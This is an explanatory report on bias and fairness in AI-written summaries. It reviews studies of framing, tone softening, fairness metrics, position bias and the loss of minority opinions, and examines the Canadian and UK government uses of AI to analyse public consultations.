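Pastorino and Moosavi found that larger language models often frame the news more than human writers do, which seems to conflict with the softening described above. Their benchmark, *Frame In, Frame Out*, contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, generated by 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation. An expert who labelled 320 of the summaries agreed with 77.8 per cent of the three models' "framed" labels, and judged 16.3 per cent of the summaries they had labelled "not framed" to be framed.

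Those two figures correct the jury's counts. If the jury calls a share p of a system's summaries framed, the system's calibrated framing rate is

FR = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

For example, if the jury labels 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the calibrated rate is about 53 per cent. Human-written summaries of political news were framed at roughly that rate, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it. Human writers framed only 31 per cent of health and science stories, and many of the larger models exceeded that rate too.

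The comparison with human writers is uncertain because the expert checked only machine-written summaries. The same correction is applied to the human-written ones, on which the jury may make different mistakes. Longer texts were also somewhat more likely to count as framed. The systems range from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, well behind the models in current browsers. Systems with extra training on this BBC collection had lower framing rates, which suggests that the examples a model learns from affect how much it frames.

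Pastorino and Moosavi also didn't label the source articles for framing. A summary that calls the sale of mislabelled meat a growing scandal may have inherited that frame from the BBC article, or the system may have added it to a neutral one. The benchmark counts both cases the same way, so a high framing rate doesn't show how much of the slant came from the source.

The results can therefore all be true. A browser could soften a partisan article and still write a more interpretive sentence than a BBC journalist would. Framing also doesn't have to favour a party. The phrase "growing scandal" influences how readers judge the meat story, but a rater looking for left or right would probably score it as neutral. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) counts changes of sentiment, which differ from political slant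 because a summary can become gloomier without moving left or right.

Liu and colleagues earlier found that more than half of summaries changed an article's political label, which is harder to reconcile with the browser results. About a quarter of their machine-written summaries moved to the partisan extremes, which hardly happened in the browsers. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The labelling program probably explains part of it too, because it also classified 38 per cent of the human-written summaries in the BBC collection as having moved all the way from left to right. BBC summaries seem unlikely to reverse the politics of their own articles so often.

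### Is softening a gain or a loss?

An editor who tones down a column changes what readers learn about its writer. A browser that summarizes the column can make the same change for millions of readers, who didn't ask for it and can't see it unless they open the original.

Readers arguably benefit when a summary tones down an article's partisan or negative language. The browser audit cites evidence that partisan news increases polarisation and hostility towards the other party, and that negative reporting drives many people away from news altogether. Someone who only wants to know what a senator proposed loses little if the summary leaves out the reporter's indignation.

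Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, treat the same change as a loss. In their example, campaign groups strongly condemn a US climate plan and a journalist quotes them word for word. A summary might report only that the groups "criticized" the plan, which is accurate but doesn't show whether they were outraged or had a few reservations. The paper uses "moral framing" to mean language that presents an action as right or wrong, and its authors argue that journalists convey information to readers when they choose or quote such language.

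One study tested how much of an article's slant survives in AI summaries of 60 news articles, each limited to 200 words. The articles had an average of 4.3 quotations, of which 2.3 contained a morally charged word. Summaries produced by a plain request kept an average of 1.2 quotations, of which only 0.4 contained a charged word. Any short summary has to drop quotations, but the charged ones were dropped at a higher rate than quotations overall.

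Liscio and colleagues then tried to keep more of the article's framing in the summaries. In one prompt, they asked the model to preserve it. In another, they listed charged words from the article, picked out by a program trained on human annotations, and asked the model to keep as many as it could. Eight media experts rated how well the summaries preserved the framing on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain summaries averaged 2.8, those made with the simple request 3.5, and those made with the word list 4.0. Ratings from members of the public improved less, from 3.2 with the plain request to 3.4 with the list.

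Asking a model to preserve moral language can also lead it to invent some. Of the points the experts made in explaining their ratings of the simple request, 14 per cent were that the summary had added moral language to a neutral passage. The share rose to 23 per cent when the model had to find the charged words itself, but was under 3 per cent with the plain request and with the word list. These shares are rough because the experts covered only 24 articles, but they suggest that a user who asks a summariser to keep the author's tone may also get moral language the author didn't use.

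Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that summaries that faithfully preserve the original's tone could reinforce stereotypes and amplify the original's biases. Softening the tone carries a less obvious risk. Readers can tell from strong language that they are reading one side's case. A softened summary of a partisan column may remove that cue but keep the column's choice of facts, which could leave readers more trusting than the original would have.

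A summary can avoid some of this slant by attributing the opinion, for example by reporting that the columnist calls the plan a betrayal. The reader then learns how strongly the columnist feels without the summary endorsing the view. But attribution doesn't restore facts that the column left out. Liscio and colleagues propose giving readers two summaries, one that keeps the article's framing and one that neutralises it. Readers could then see the difference, but they would have twice as much to read.

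## When sources disagree, whose facts and views reach the summary?

A summariser that condenses one article can keep its slant or soften it. When several sources disagree, the summariser also has to divide a short text among them, and judging whether it did so fairly requires a standard of fairness. Researchers have proposed several standards, and the same summary can be fair by one of the main ones and unfair by another.

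### Fair shares of the text

An early definition for summaries that a model writes in its own words comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. Under their definition, a fair summary doesn't underrepresent the views of any group in the material. The groups might be shopkeepers and cyclists, or customers who gave one star and customers who gave five. Let sₖ be group k's share of the source text, tₖ its share of the summary and K the number of groups. Zhang and colleagues describe two main targets:

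- Ratio fairness: tₖ = sₖ, so a group that wrote 70 per cent of the source gets 70 per cent of the summary.
- Equal fairness: tₖ = 1/K, so every group gets the same space.

They leave the choice to the user but test for ratio fairness, which later work calls proportional representation. A summary fails only if any group's share of the summary is less than 80 per cent of its share of the source material (tₖ < 0.8 × sₖ).

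Language models from 2023 often failed the test. GPT-4 failed on 39 per cent of sets of restaurant reviews, 75 per cent of sets of product reviews and 97 per cent of extracts from US Supreme Court hearings. The restaurant reviews had three groups, the product reviews five and the hearings up to ten speakers. A summary fails if even one group or speaker gets less than a proportional share, so the larger numbers probably explain part of the increase. Summaries written by people did no better. On product reviews, 92 to 95 per cent of them failed, depending on how the software matched summary to source, compared with 68 to 93 per cent for GPT-3.5. Either people nearly always write unfair summaries, or they don't aim for proportional shares.

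### One sentence for seventy letters

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, object that proportional representation ignores repetition. If many people make the same point, one sentence can report it for all of them, and more sentences would only repeat it. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, counts the documents a summary covers instead of the space each group gets.

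To calculate it, software splits the summary into simple sentences that each state one fact and removes near-duplicates. A model trained to judge whether one text supports another then estimates, for every document and every sentence, the probability that the document supports the sentence. Let cₖ be the average of these probabilities over group k's documents and all the sentences, and c the average over everyone's documents. Then

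EC = (1/K) × Σₖ |c − cₖ|

The symbol Σₖ means a sum over the groups. A score of 0 means a document's chance of being reflected in the summary doesn't depend on the group it came from.

The road-closure letters show how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose the seventy shopkeepers all use a template with seven complaints, the twenty cyclists all make the same two points, and the ten disabled residents all attach the same condition to their support. A short summary gives each group one sentence. A longer one gives each point a sentence, so the shopkeepers get seven, the cyclists two and the disabled residents one.

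| | Letters | Sentences in the short summary | Sentences in the long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | 70 | 1 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Disabled residents | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional representation | | Fails | Passes |
| Equal Coverage (0 is best) | | 0 | 0.31 |

In the short summary, shopkeepers wrote 70 per cent of the letters but get 33 per cent of the sentences, well below the 56 per cent minimum that the tolerance allows. But every letter supports one sentence in three, so c and all three values of cₖ are 1/3 and the Equal Coverage score is a perfect 0. In the long summary, the sentences match the letters, at 70, 20 and 10 per cent. But a shopkeeper's letter supports seven sentences in ten, while a disabled resident's letter supports only one in ten. The average over all the letters is 0.54, and the score is (0.16 + 0.34 + 0.44) / 3, or about 0.31.

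For a councillor, the short summary is probably better, provided it shows how common each view is. Li and colleagues point out that a word such as "most" can do this in almost no space. But Equal Coverage doesn't check for such words, so three sentences that gave no hint of how common the views were would also score 0.

Equal Coverage also rewards attention to groups whose members say different things. If the ten disabled residents each set a different condition and the short summary mentions only one, no sentence reflects the other nine letters, and the score worsens from 0 to 0.11. Proportional representation would count the sentence about that one condition in full.

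Li and colleagues tested the two standards on 25 sets of product reviews where the standards led to different verdicts. Three people read each set and rated its summary. Their ratings agreed with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in 8. This is modest support for Equal Coverage, and the test only covered short reviews that were either positive or negative.

A fair average can also hide a consistent tilt. If a system gives cyclists too much attention in half its summaries and too little in the other half, each summary is unfair but cyclists as a group don't lose out. Li and colleagues' second measure, Coverage Parity, detects the case where they do. For each document, it takes the difference between that document's coverage and the average for its set. It then averages the differences for each group over all the summaries a system has written, so that opposite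 errors cancel:

CP = (1/K) × Σₖ |average difference for group k|

The sign of each average, before taking the absolute value, shows whether the group gets too much attention or too little.

Li and colleagues tested thirteen language models from 2023 and 2024, and all of them gave too much weight to negative product reviews. Every model also overrepresented left-leaning tweets, but most overrepresented right-leaning news articles. On product reviews, nearly all the models examined more closely favoured the majority opinion. This tendency matters more when a consultation draws thousands of comments.

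In all five collections of texts, sentences picked at random from the documents scored at least as well on Equal Coverage as every language model. This is probably a weakness of the measure. A random sentence tends to reflect only the document it came from, so coverage is low for every group and the gaps between groups are small. A summary that reflected nothing in the documents would score a perfect 0. Equal Coverage therefore needs to be used with a measure of how much the summary covers.

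### Contradictions and unreliable sources

Both standards treat every document as equally deserving of attention. That works for letters from residents, where each opinion counts because a resident holds it, but less well for a dispute over facts. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) explains that Wikipedia's neutrality rule weights viewpoints by their presence in reliable sources. A view found in few reliable sources gets less space, though a source can be biased and still be reliable. Editors can't apply the rule as a formula, because someone has to judge which sources are reliable.

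Summarisers can also smooth over a contradiction. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, discusses one source that reports 15,000 casualties and another that reports 1,500. Averaging them would give 8,250, which neither source supports. A better summary gives both figures and says who reported each. But if one figure comes from a demonstrably false account, presenting the two as equals creates a false balance. The researchers therefore want summarisers to check facts as well as preserve disagreements. No measure of coverage can check facts, since it only records whether the summary includes a claim.

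### Slanted facts from three sides

News outlets can also differ in which true facts they report. Lai and colleagues built a benchmark called PoliFrameQA to trace which of those facts end up in an answer. It has 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event. The articles are short excerpts, 87 words on average, from AllSides, a website that rates the politics of news outlets. Each excerpt contains enough information to answer the question by itself, so differences between answers can't come from one side's article lacking the information.

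OpenAI's GPT-4o mini first answered each question three times, using one article each time. Software then broke these answers into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single checkable claim, and sorted about 71,400 of them:

- About 47,000 were shared, meaning that at least two sides reported them.
- About 19,200 came from one side only but were neutral.
- About 5,200 came from one side only and were slanted, meaning that including them could sway a reader.

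Five annotators judged whether each fact in a sample of 594 one-sided facts was slanted, given what the other two sides had written. None called "Netanyahu is 70 years old" slanted, while all five called "President Trump supports anti-immigrant policies" slanted. Many cases were less clear, and agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software that labelled the full collection matched the annotators' majority about as well as one annotator matched the others, so individual labels are rough but comparisons between models are useful.

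The models then received all three articles with the question. Lai and colleagues scored each answer in three ways:

- Coverage = (shared and neutral facts that the answer includes) / (all shared and neutral facts)
- BiasRatio = (slanted facts that the answer includes) / (all facts in the answer)
- SBias, for each side = (that side's slanted facts that the answer includes) / (all of that side's slanted facts)

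Suppose the articles contain 20 shared or neutral facts, and the right-leaning article adds two slanted ones. An answer states 15 facts, including ten of those 20 and one of the two slanted ones. Its Coverage is 50 per cent, its BiasRatio is 1/15, or about 7 per cent, and its SBias for the right is 50 per cent.

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
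| GPT-4o mini | 58.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |

The answers reproduced roughly half or more of each side's slanted facts. They included slanted facts about as often as other facts, which suggests that the models weren't filtering out the slanted ones. Lai and colleagues leave GPT-4o mini out of their rankings because it wrote the answers that the reference facts came from, which gives it an advantage in matching them.

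Llama 2's low BiasRatio is misleading, because the model still reproduced more than half of each side's slant. Other material probably diluted the slanted facts in its answers, which averaged 125 words on a subset of 500 questions, the longest average among the eight models Lai and colleagues measured. They attribute the low ratio to the model producing fewer facts, but their word counts make that explanation less likely.

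Newer and larger models were no better. On the same 500 questions, six models from the Qwen and Llama families, released in 2024 and 2025, had BiasRatios between 9 and 12 per cent. They included 35 to 39 per cent of the shared and neutral facts but 41 to 66 per cent of the slanted ones. The study doesn't explain the gap. It may arise because many of the questions call for interpretation, such as how an association with Donald Trump influenced a candidate's victory, and interpretive claims may be the most likely to be slanted. Within each family, a model about ten times larger reproduced 3 to 13 percentage points more slant from each of the three sides, though some increases are within the margin of error. Prompting and extra training mostly made answers less informative without filtering out the slant.

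The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters. Lai and colleagues didn't compare any frontier models, so their results don't show how the strongest current systems handle the same articles.

The evidence that models favour a particular side is much weaker. In the full test, the four ranked models reproduced more of the right's slanted facts than the centre's, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but none of the gaps was statistically significant. For Llama 2, the plausible range ran from 1.3 points in the centre's favour to 7.5 in the right's. Each side has only about one slanted fact per question, so a few answers can change the result. Lai and colleagues ran three of the models again on 100 questions, changing only the random choices in word selection, and the gap changed direction between runs for two of them. Several of the newer models reproduced the centre's slant most.

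Even a reliable lead for the right would be hard to interpret, because every prompt put the left's articles first and the right's last. The lead could come from a tendency to favour the last text in the prompt rather than a preference for the right.

### Who drops out of a parliamentary debate

A summary of a debate can leave a speaker out or misrepresent what they said. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, distinguish these two failures in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contain 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They chose old debates because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarised each debate in four ways, using each way once on the original-language text and once on the English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

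Standard scores detect either failure poorly. In an invented debate about buying doughnuts, a summary that swapped the positions of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72 out of 1 for similarity to the original, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had another model, Qwen3, extract everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, and compared that extract with the speaker's own speech. With this method, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. Human annotators checked a sample of the extractions and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

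When the models summarised a whole debate in one step, a speaker's place in the running order made a large difference. The researchers fitted a curve for each model, in which x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end, and μ is the expected score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the curve is

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x²

For a speaker in the middle, x is 0.5, the right-hand side is about −1.55 and μ is about 0.18. The same calculation for all five models gives:

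| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small open-weight models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and completely left out many in the middle. GPT-5 was the most even. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern. Summarising each speech separately, and then summarising the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across speeches, considerably reduced the differences between speakers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the middle speaker's expected score rose from 0.18 to 0.26, but the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

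Language had a smaller effect than speaking order. Speakers of languages with less text online, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles, were generally summarized less faithfully. Surprisingly, this gap remained when the summaries were based on the official English translations. The translations may have lost some meaning, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. The scoring may also contribute to the gap, because it compares an English extract with the original speech and is probably less reliable for languages such as Maltese than for French or German.

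Most of the models represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties in their summaries, and the gap was clearest in the Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues traced this mainly to the summaries omitting more of what other parties' speakers had said, with less evidence that they distorted it. In Phi-4, the gap appeared only after the step-by-step method restored the missing speakers. These comparisons adjust for speaking order, but the published formula has no term for speech length or the speaker's role in the debate. If one party's speakers gave longer or more detailed speeches, that could account for some of the gap.

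Speaking order raises a similar problem, because real debates aren't shuffled. Opening speakers may set out the proposal that everyone else discusses, so a good human summary might give them more room too. That can't fully explain the models' preferences, though, because some models favoured early speakers and others favoured late ones in the same debates.

### Position in a long input

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of sources affects a summary, separately from their content. The study used 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, with one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral in each set. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with an instruction to represent all sides fairly. Whatever an article's stance, the summary was closer to it in meaning when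 it came first. Whether it came second or third made no difference.

The effect was small. Coming first raised an article's similarity score by 0.02 to 0.04, and position accounted for 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support, showed no significant effect. Ma suggests that the first article influences the vocabulary and structure of the argument more than the facts, but the scores alone can't show that. The test also covered only one model and one topic.

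Other studies also find that position matters, but its effect varies. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of product reviews and news interviews matched the beginning of the source slightly more closely than the middle or end, and about 4 to 8 per cent clearly favoured the beginning. *ARC* (2025) found that models summarising long legal cases drew most on arguments from the beginning and end, but the link between position and coverage was weaker in a second collection of texts. Document length and type both seem to matter, so a result for legal judgments may not apply to a short pile of letters.

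Part of the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weights each earlier token when it predicts the next one. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews evidence that tokens near the start and end of the input get high weights whether or not they are relevant. The first tokens also receive surplus attention, even when they carry little meaning. This tendency seems to come from pretraining. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), Llama 2 models without instruction tuning had a stronger position bias than the chat versions made from them.

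Newer models have largely overcome position bias when they only need to find a fact. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and moved that document through five positions. For English questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions, and DeepSeek V4's by 2.7. Earlier research had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Accuracy varied even less for models that reason at length before answering.

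Position bias is easier to avoid when finding a fact than when writing a summary. If only one of 20 documents has the answer, a model that reads them all properly will pick the right one wherever it is. A debate summary must leave out most of the content of dozens of relevant speeches, so even a slight preference for early text can decide which speakers are included. Claude Sonnet 4's steep decline after the opening speeches is therefore compatible with good results on fact-finding. Comparable tests of debate summaries by the newest models would show whether the improvement carries over.

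Order can also distort measurements of fairness, because researchers often ask an AI judge which of two summaries is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, showing every pair in both orders and requiring them to choose a winner. The most consistent judge picked the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24 per cent of pairs, while DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 53 per cent. A researcher who shows each pair only once can't tell those verdicts from real preferences.

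## What happens to minority opinions when thousands of comments are condensed?

A council can check a summary of 100 letters by reading the letters. But some UK government consultations draw more than 100,000 responses, and few readers of the summary will look at more than a handful of them. Readers are therefore unlikely to notice if the summary leaves out an unusual opinion. A system can drop the opinion when it picks which comments to read or when it condenses the ones it picked.

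### Sampling the comments, then summarising the sample

Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, posts AI summaries of what its users write. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared the emotions in all the users' posts on a subject, in the posts the AI sampled, and in the finished summary. The sample was more positive than the full set, and the summary was more positive still.

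The two shifts add up. If p is the share of positive content at each stage, then

p(summary) − p(all) = [p(sample) − p(all)] + [p(summary) − p(sample)]

Suppose 60 per cent of all posts are positive, but 70 per cent of the sampled posts and 85 per cent of the summary are positive. Sampling then accounts for 10 points of the 25-percentage-point increase, and summarising accounts for 15. Someone who checked the summary only against the sampled posts would miss the 10 points that came from sampling.

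Even a random sample can miss rare opinions. If a share q of commenters hold a view, the chance that a sample of n comments misses it is about (1 − q)ⁿ. For a view held by one commenter in a hundred, that chance is 37 per cent with a sample of 100 comments and 5 per cent with a sample of 300.

Liu and Zhang also compared changes in public sentiment with and without AI summaries and found that the summaries alone didn't affect it significantly. Their evidence comes from one platform and concerns emotions, so it doesn't show that other summarisers lean towards the positive.

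### Unusual opinions in a full set

Current models can read a thousand short comments in one prompt, which removes the need to sample. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests the summaries they produce. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions by asking 300 people in the United States to write one on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models summarised these opinions in batches of various sizes. Then 4,500 other people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it. The researchers call the collection DeliberationBank.

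The researchers used the ratings to train a small program that predicts how a person with a given opinion would score a given summary, from 0 to 1, and then used it to compare 18 models. The average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, with GPT-5 mini the highest. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the prompt grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets of opinions. Another explanation may be that the first hundred opinions already cover most of the common points. Further opinions would then mainly add rare points, and including those in a summary would barely change its average score across everyone.

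To study those rare points directly, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, US tariffs and how AI changes people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways.

One was self-reported. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and everyone who answered yes counted as a minority.

The other was statistical. Software turned each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then sorted the tariff opinions by stance (positive, negative or neutral) and the AI opinions into eight topics. Within each group it calculated a local outlier factor, which in simplified form is

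LOF = (average density around the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours) / (density around the opinion itself)

Density measures how close together opinions lie, and an opinion with a factor of 2 is in a region half as dense as its neighbours' regions. For tariffs, the 10% of people in each stance group whose opinions had the highest factors counted as a minority. One of them thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race.

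The judge scored both kinds of minority lower than everyone else on representation, in nearly all the models:

| | Self-reported minority | Statistical outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | gap of up to 0.08 | average gap of 0.03 |
| How AI changes life | gap of about 0.02 | average gap of 0.04 |

These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but so is the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models on representation, at 0.05 to 0.1. When the researchers picked groups of the same sizes at random, the gap shrank to 0.001 or 0.002, so comparing a small group with a large one doesn't explain the result.

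The random groups can't rule out a fault in the judge, however. Its scores correlate with people's at only about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. The best general-purpose model the researchers tried as a judge reached only about 0.20, but 0.48 still leaves a lot of room for error. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but if the judge consistently gave low scores to hesitant or oddly worded opinions, the same gap would appear even if the summaries were fair. Many of the self-reported minority did write hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure".

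The two definitions also pick out different people, with an overlap of less than 10 per cent. Somebody who brews kombucha with AI's help has an unusual answer but may not feel like an outsider. Hundreds of others may have said the same thing as somebody who feels alone in doubting the tariffs. Neither definition refers to the losing side of a vote. The outlier method is designed to find unusual reasons among people who take the same side, so the gap measured with it is better evidence that summaries lose rare arguments than that they lose unpopular positions.

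### Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public how it should approach AI. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent in 64,600 answers to 26 questions, and the responsible ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), used AI to analyse them. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sorted the answers into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and required the system to categorise at least 90 per cent of responses successfully. The report's text paraphrases the models' output or uses it directly. ISED describes the result as thorough and unbiased, and says outside experts helped it refine "the search for meaningful minority opinions".

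ISED also published the answers, so outsiders could check. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, traced individual submissions into two of the official summaries, one on education and skills and one on safe AI and public trust. Each summary is six sentences long. After filtering out French, very short, duplicate and off-topic answers, Mahajan had 2,496 submissions on education and 2,757 on trust. The coverage score of participant i is

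c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the participant's whole answer, and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. The cosine (cos) is higher when two texts are closer in meaning, so c(i) measures how close the participant's answer is to the most similar of the six summary sentences.

For comparison, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their answers as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The official summary had lower average coverage than the random answers. On education, it scored 0.514 against 0.565, which is 9.1 per cent lower. On trust, it scored 0.533 against 0.579, which is 8.0 per cent lower.

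This comparison probably disadvantages the official summaries more than it appears to. Members of the public answering the same questions tend to write more like each other than like a ministry, and embeddings partly reflect that similarity in style. A participant's answer can also cover several subjects in several sentences, while the official text is compared one sentence at a time. Mahajan accepts that six random answers wouldn't make a usable policy document, but argues that a good summary should still outperform them.

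The best-known result of the study is that the summaries "effectively excluded" 16.9 per cent of participants on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. Mahajan counts participants as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. If coverage scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of participants will fall below that line however good the summary is, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much the summaries left out.

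Who falls below the line is more informative. Mahajan's software grouped the submissions by meaning, and a language model named each group after reading ten typical answers:

| Group of submissions | Topic | People | Below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology implementation | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
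| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills for digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

On each topic, roughly two-thirds of the people below the line belong to groups that distrust, criticise or reject AI. The order of the groups stayed the same when Mahajan moved the line up or down, and the same groups were at a disadvantage with two other embedding models.

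There are exceptions, though. The summaries covered the group named for its scepticism about AI in education almost completely. And half of the group that wants transparency and regulation fell below the line, although the official summary opens with a sentence that seems to include them: "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance." Length may partly explain this, since the shortest fifth of submissions scored about 0.04 lower than longer ones after adjusting for other features of the text. People who fell below the line on one topic were also much more likely to do so on the other, which suggests that scores depend on how people write as well as what they think.

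Mahajan acknowledges this weakness. If a comment that AI will destroy the teaching profession is summarised as "concerns about job displacement", the score drops, although the summary has arguably included the person in more general terms. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, and tried to settle the question by counting key phrases. Only 13 per cent of the participants' phrases on education and 18 per cent of those on trust appeared in the summaries, while about four-fifths of the summaries' phrases came from participants. Mahajan calls this incompatible with good-faith compression. But the participants used more than 2,200 distinct phrases on each topic, and no six-sentence summary could include most of them.

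The official report does mention scepticism. Its summary on trust says that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", and a later passage, outside the two summaries Mahajan audited, describes respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism. But the report doesn't give numbers. In April 2026 the technology news site BetaKit, in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, searched the submissions for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and about harms in 34.6 per cent. A keyword can't show which side a writer is on, but the count makes it unlikely that worry about AI was a fringe concern in this consultation. The minister's office didn't tell BetaKit how it had weighted the responses.

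The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, criticised another part of the same report, its summary of 32 papers by the government's expert task force. Geist asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the papers' main themes and areas of disagreement. Compared with those summaries, the official version softened the experts' advice. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms, but the government presented trust as a goal everyone shared. The AI summaries would be expected to contain more disagreements because Geist had asked for them, but those disagreements do appear in the papers, which are publicly available.

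Neither critic can say whether the AI or the staff smoothed out the comments. Mahajan compared submissions with the published text and didn't use the ministry's internal classifications. Teresa Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that people often put a spin on summaries without AI.

### Counting themes with Consult

The UK government's tool, Consult, doesn't ask a model for a prose summary of all the responses. It builds a list of themes and then counts how many responses express each one. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how this works with the model GPT-4o:

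1. The model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. It reads the responses in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
3. It merges the lists, removing duplicates and combining similar themes, into "a much smaller master list".
4. It rewords the themes neutrally, so that "freedom of choice" can cover people on either side.
5. It goes through every response again and assigns it to any themes that apply.

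Between the last two steps, officials who know the policy can add, merge, split or delete themes.

Officials make a good case for this design. People analysing a large consultation by hand usually draw up the themes from a subset of responses. If they read 100, a view held by one respondent in a hundred has that same 37 per cent chance of not appearing among them. Consult draws its themes from every response. It also treats the thousandth response like the first, whereas people in an early test made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, about 2.5 per cent of the time. One Scottish official liked that analysts were "not projecting your own preconceived ideas". Consult is also fast and cheap. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water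 industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking them. The government estimates that analysing consultations by hand takes 75,000 working days a year.

The evaluations measure accuracy with an F1 score, which compares the themes Consult gave a response with those a reviewer gave it:

F1 = 2 × shared themes / (Consult's themes + reviewer's themes)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. The evaluators average this score over all responses that received a theme from Consult, the reviewer or both.

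| Consultation | Consult and reviewer | Two reviewers or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish figures come from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025), and the figures on benefits come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The incubator, the government team that built Consult, ran both evaluations.

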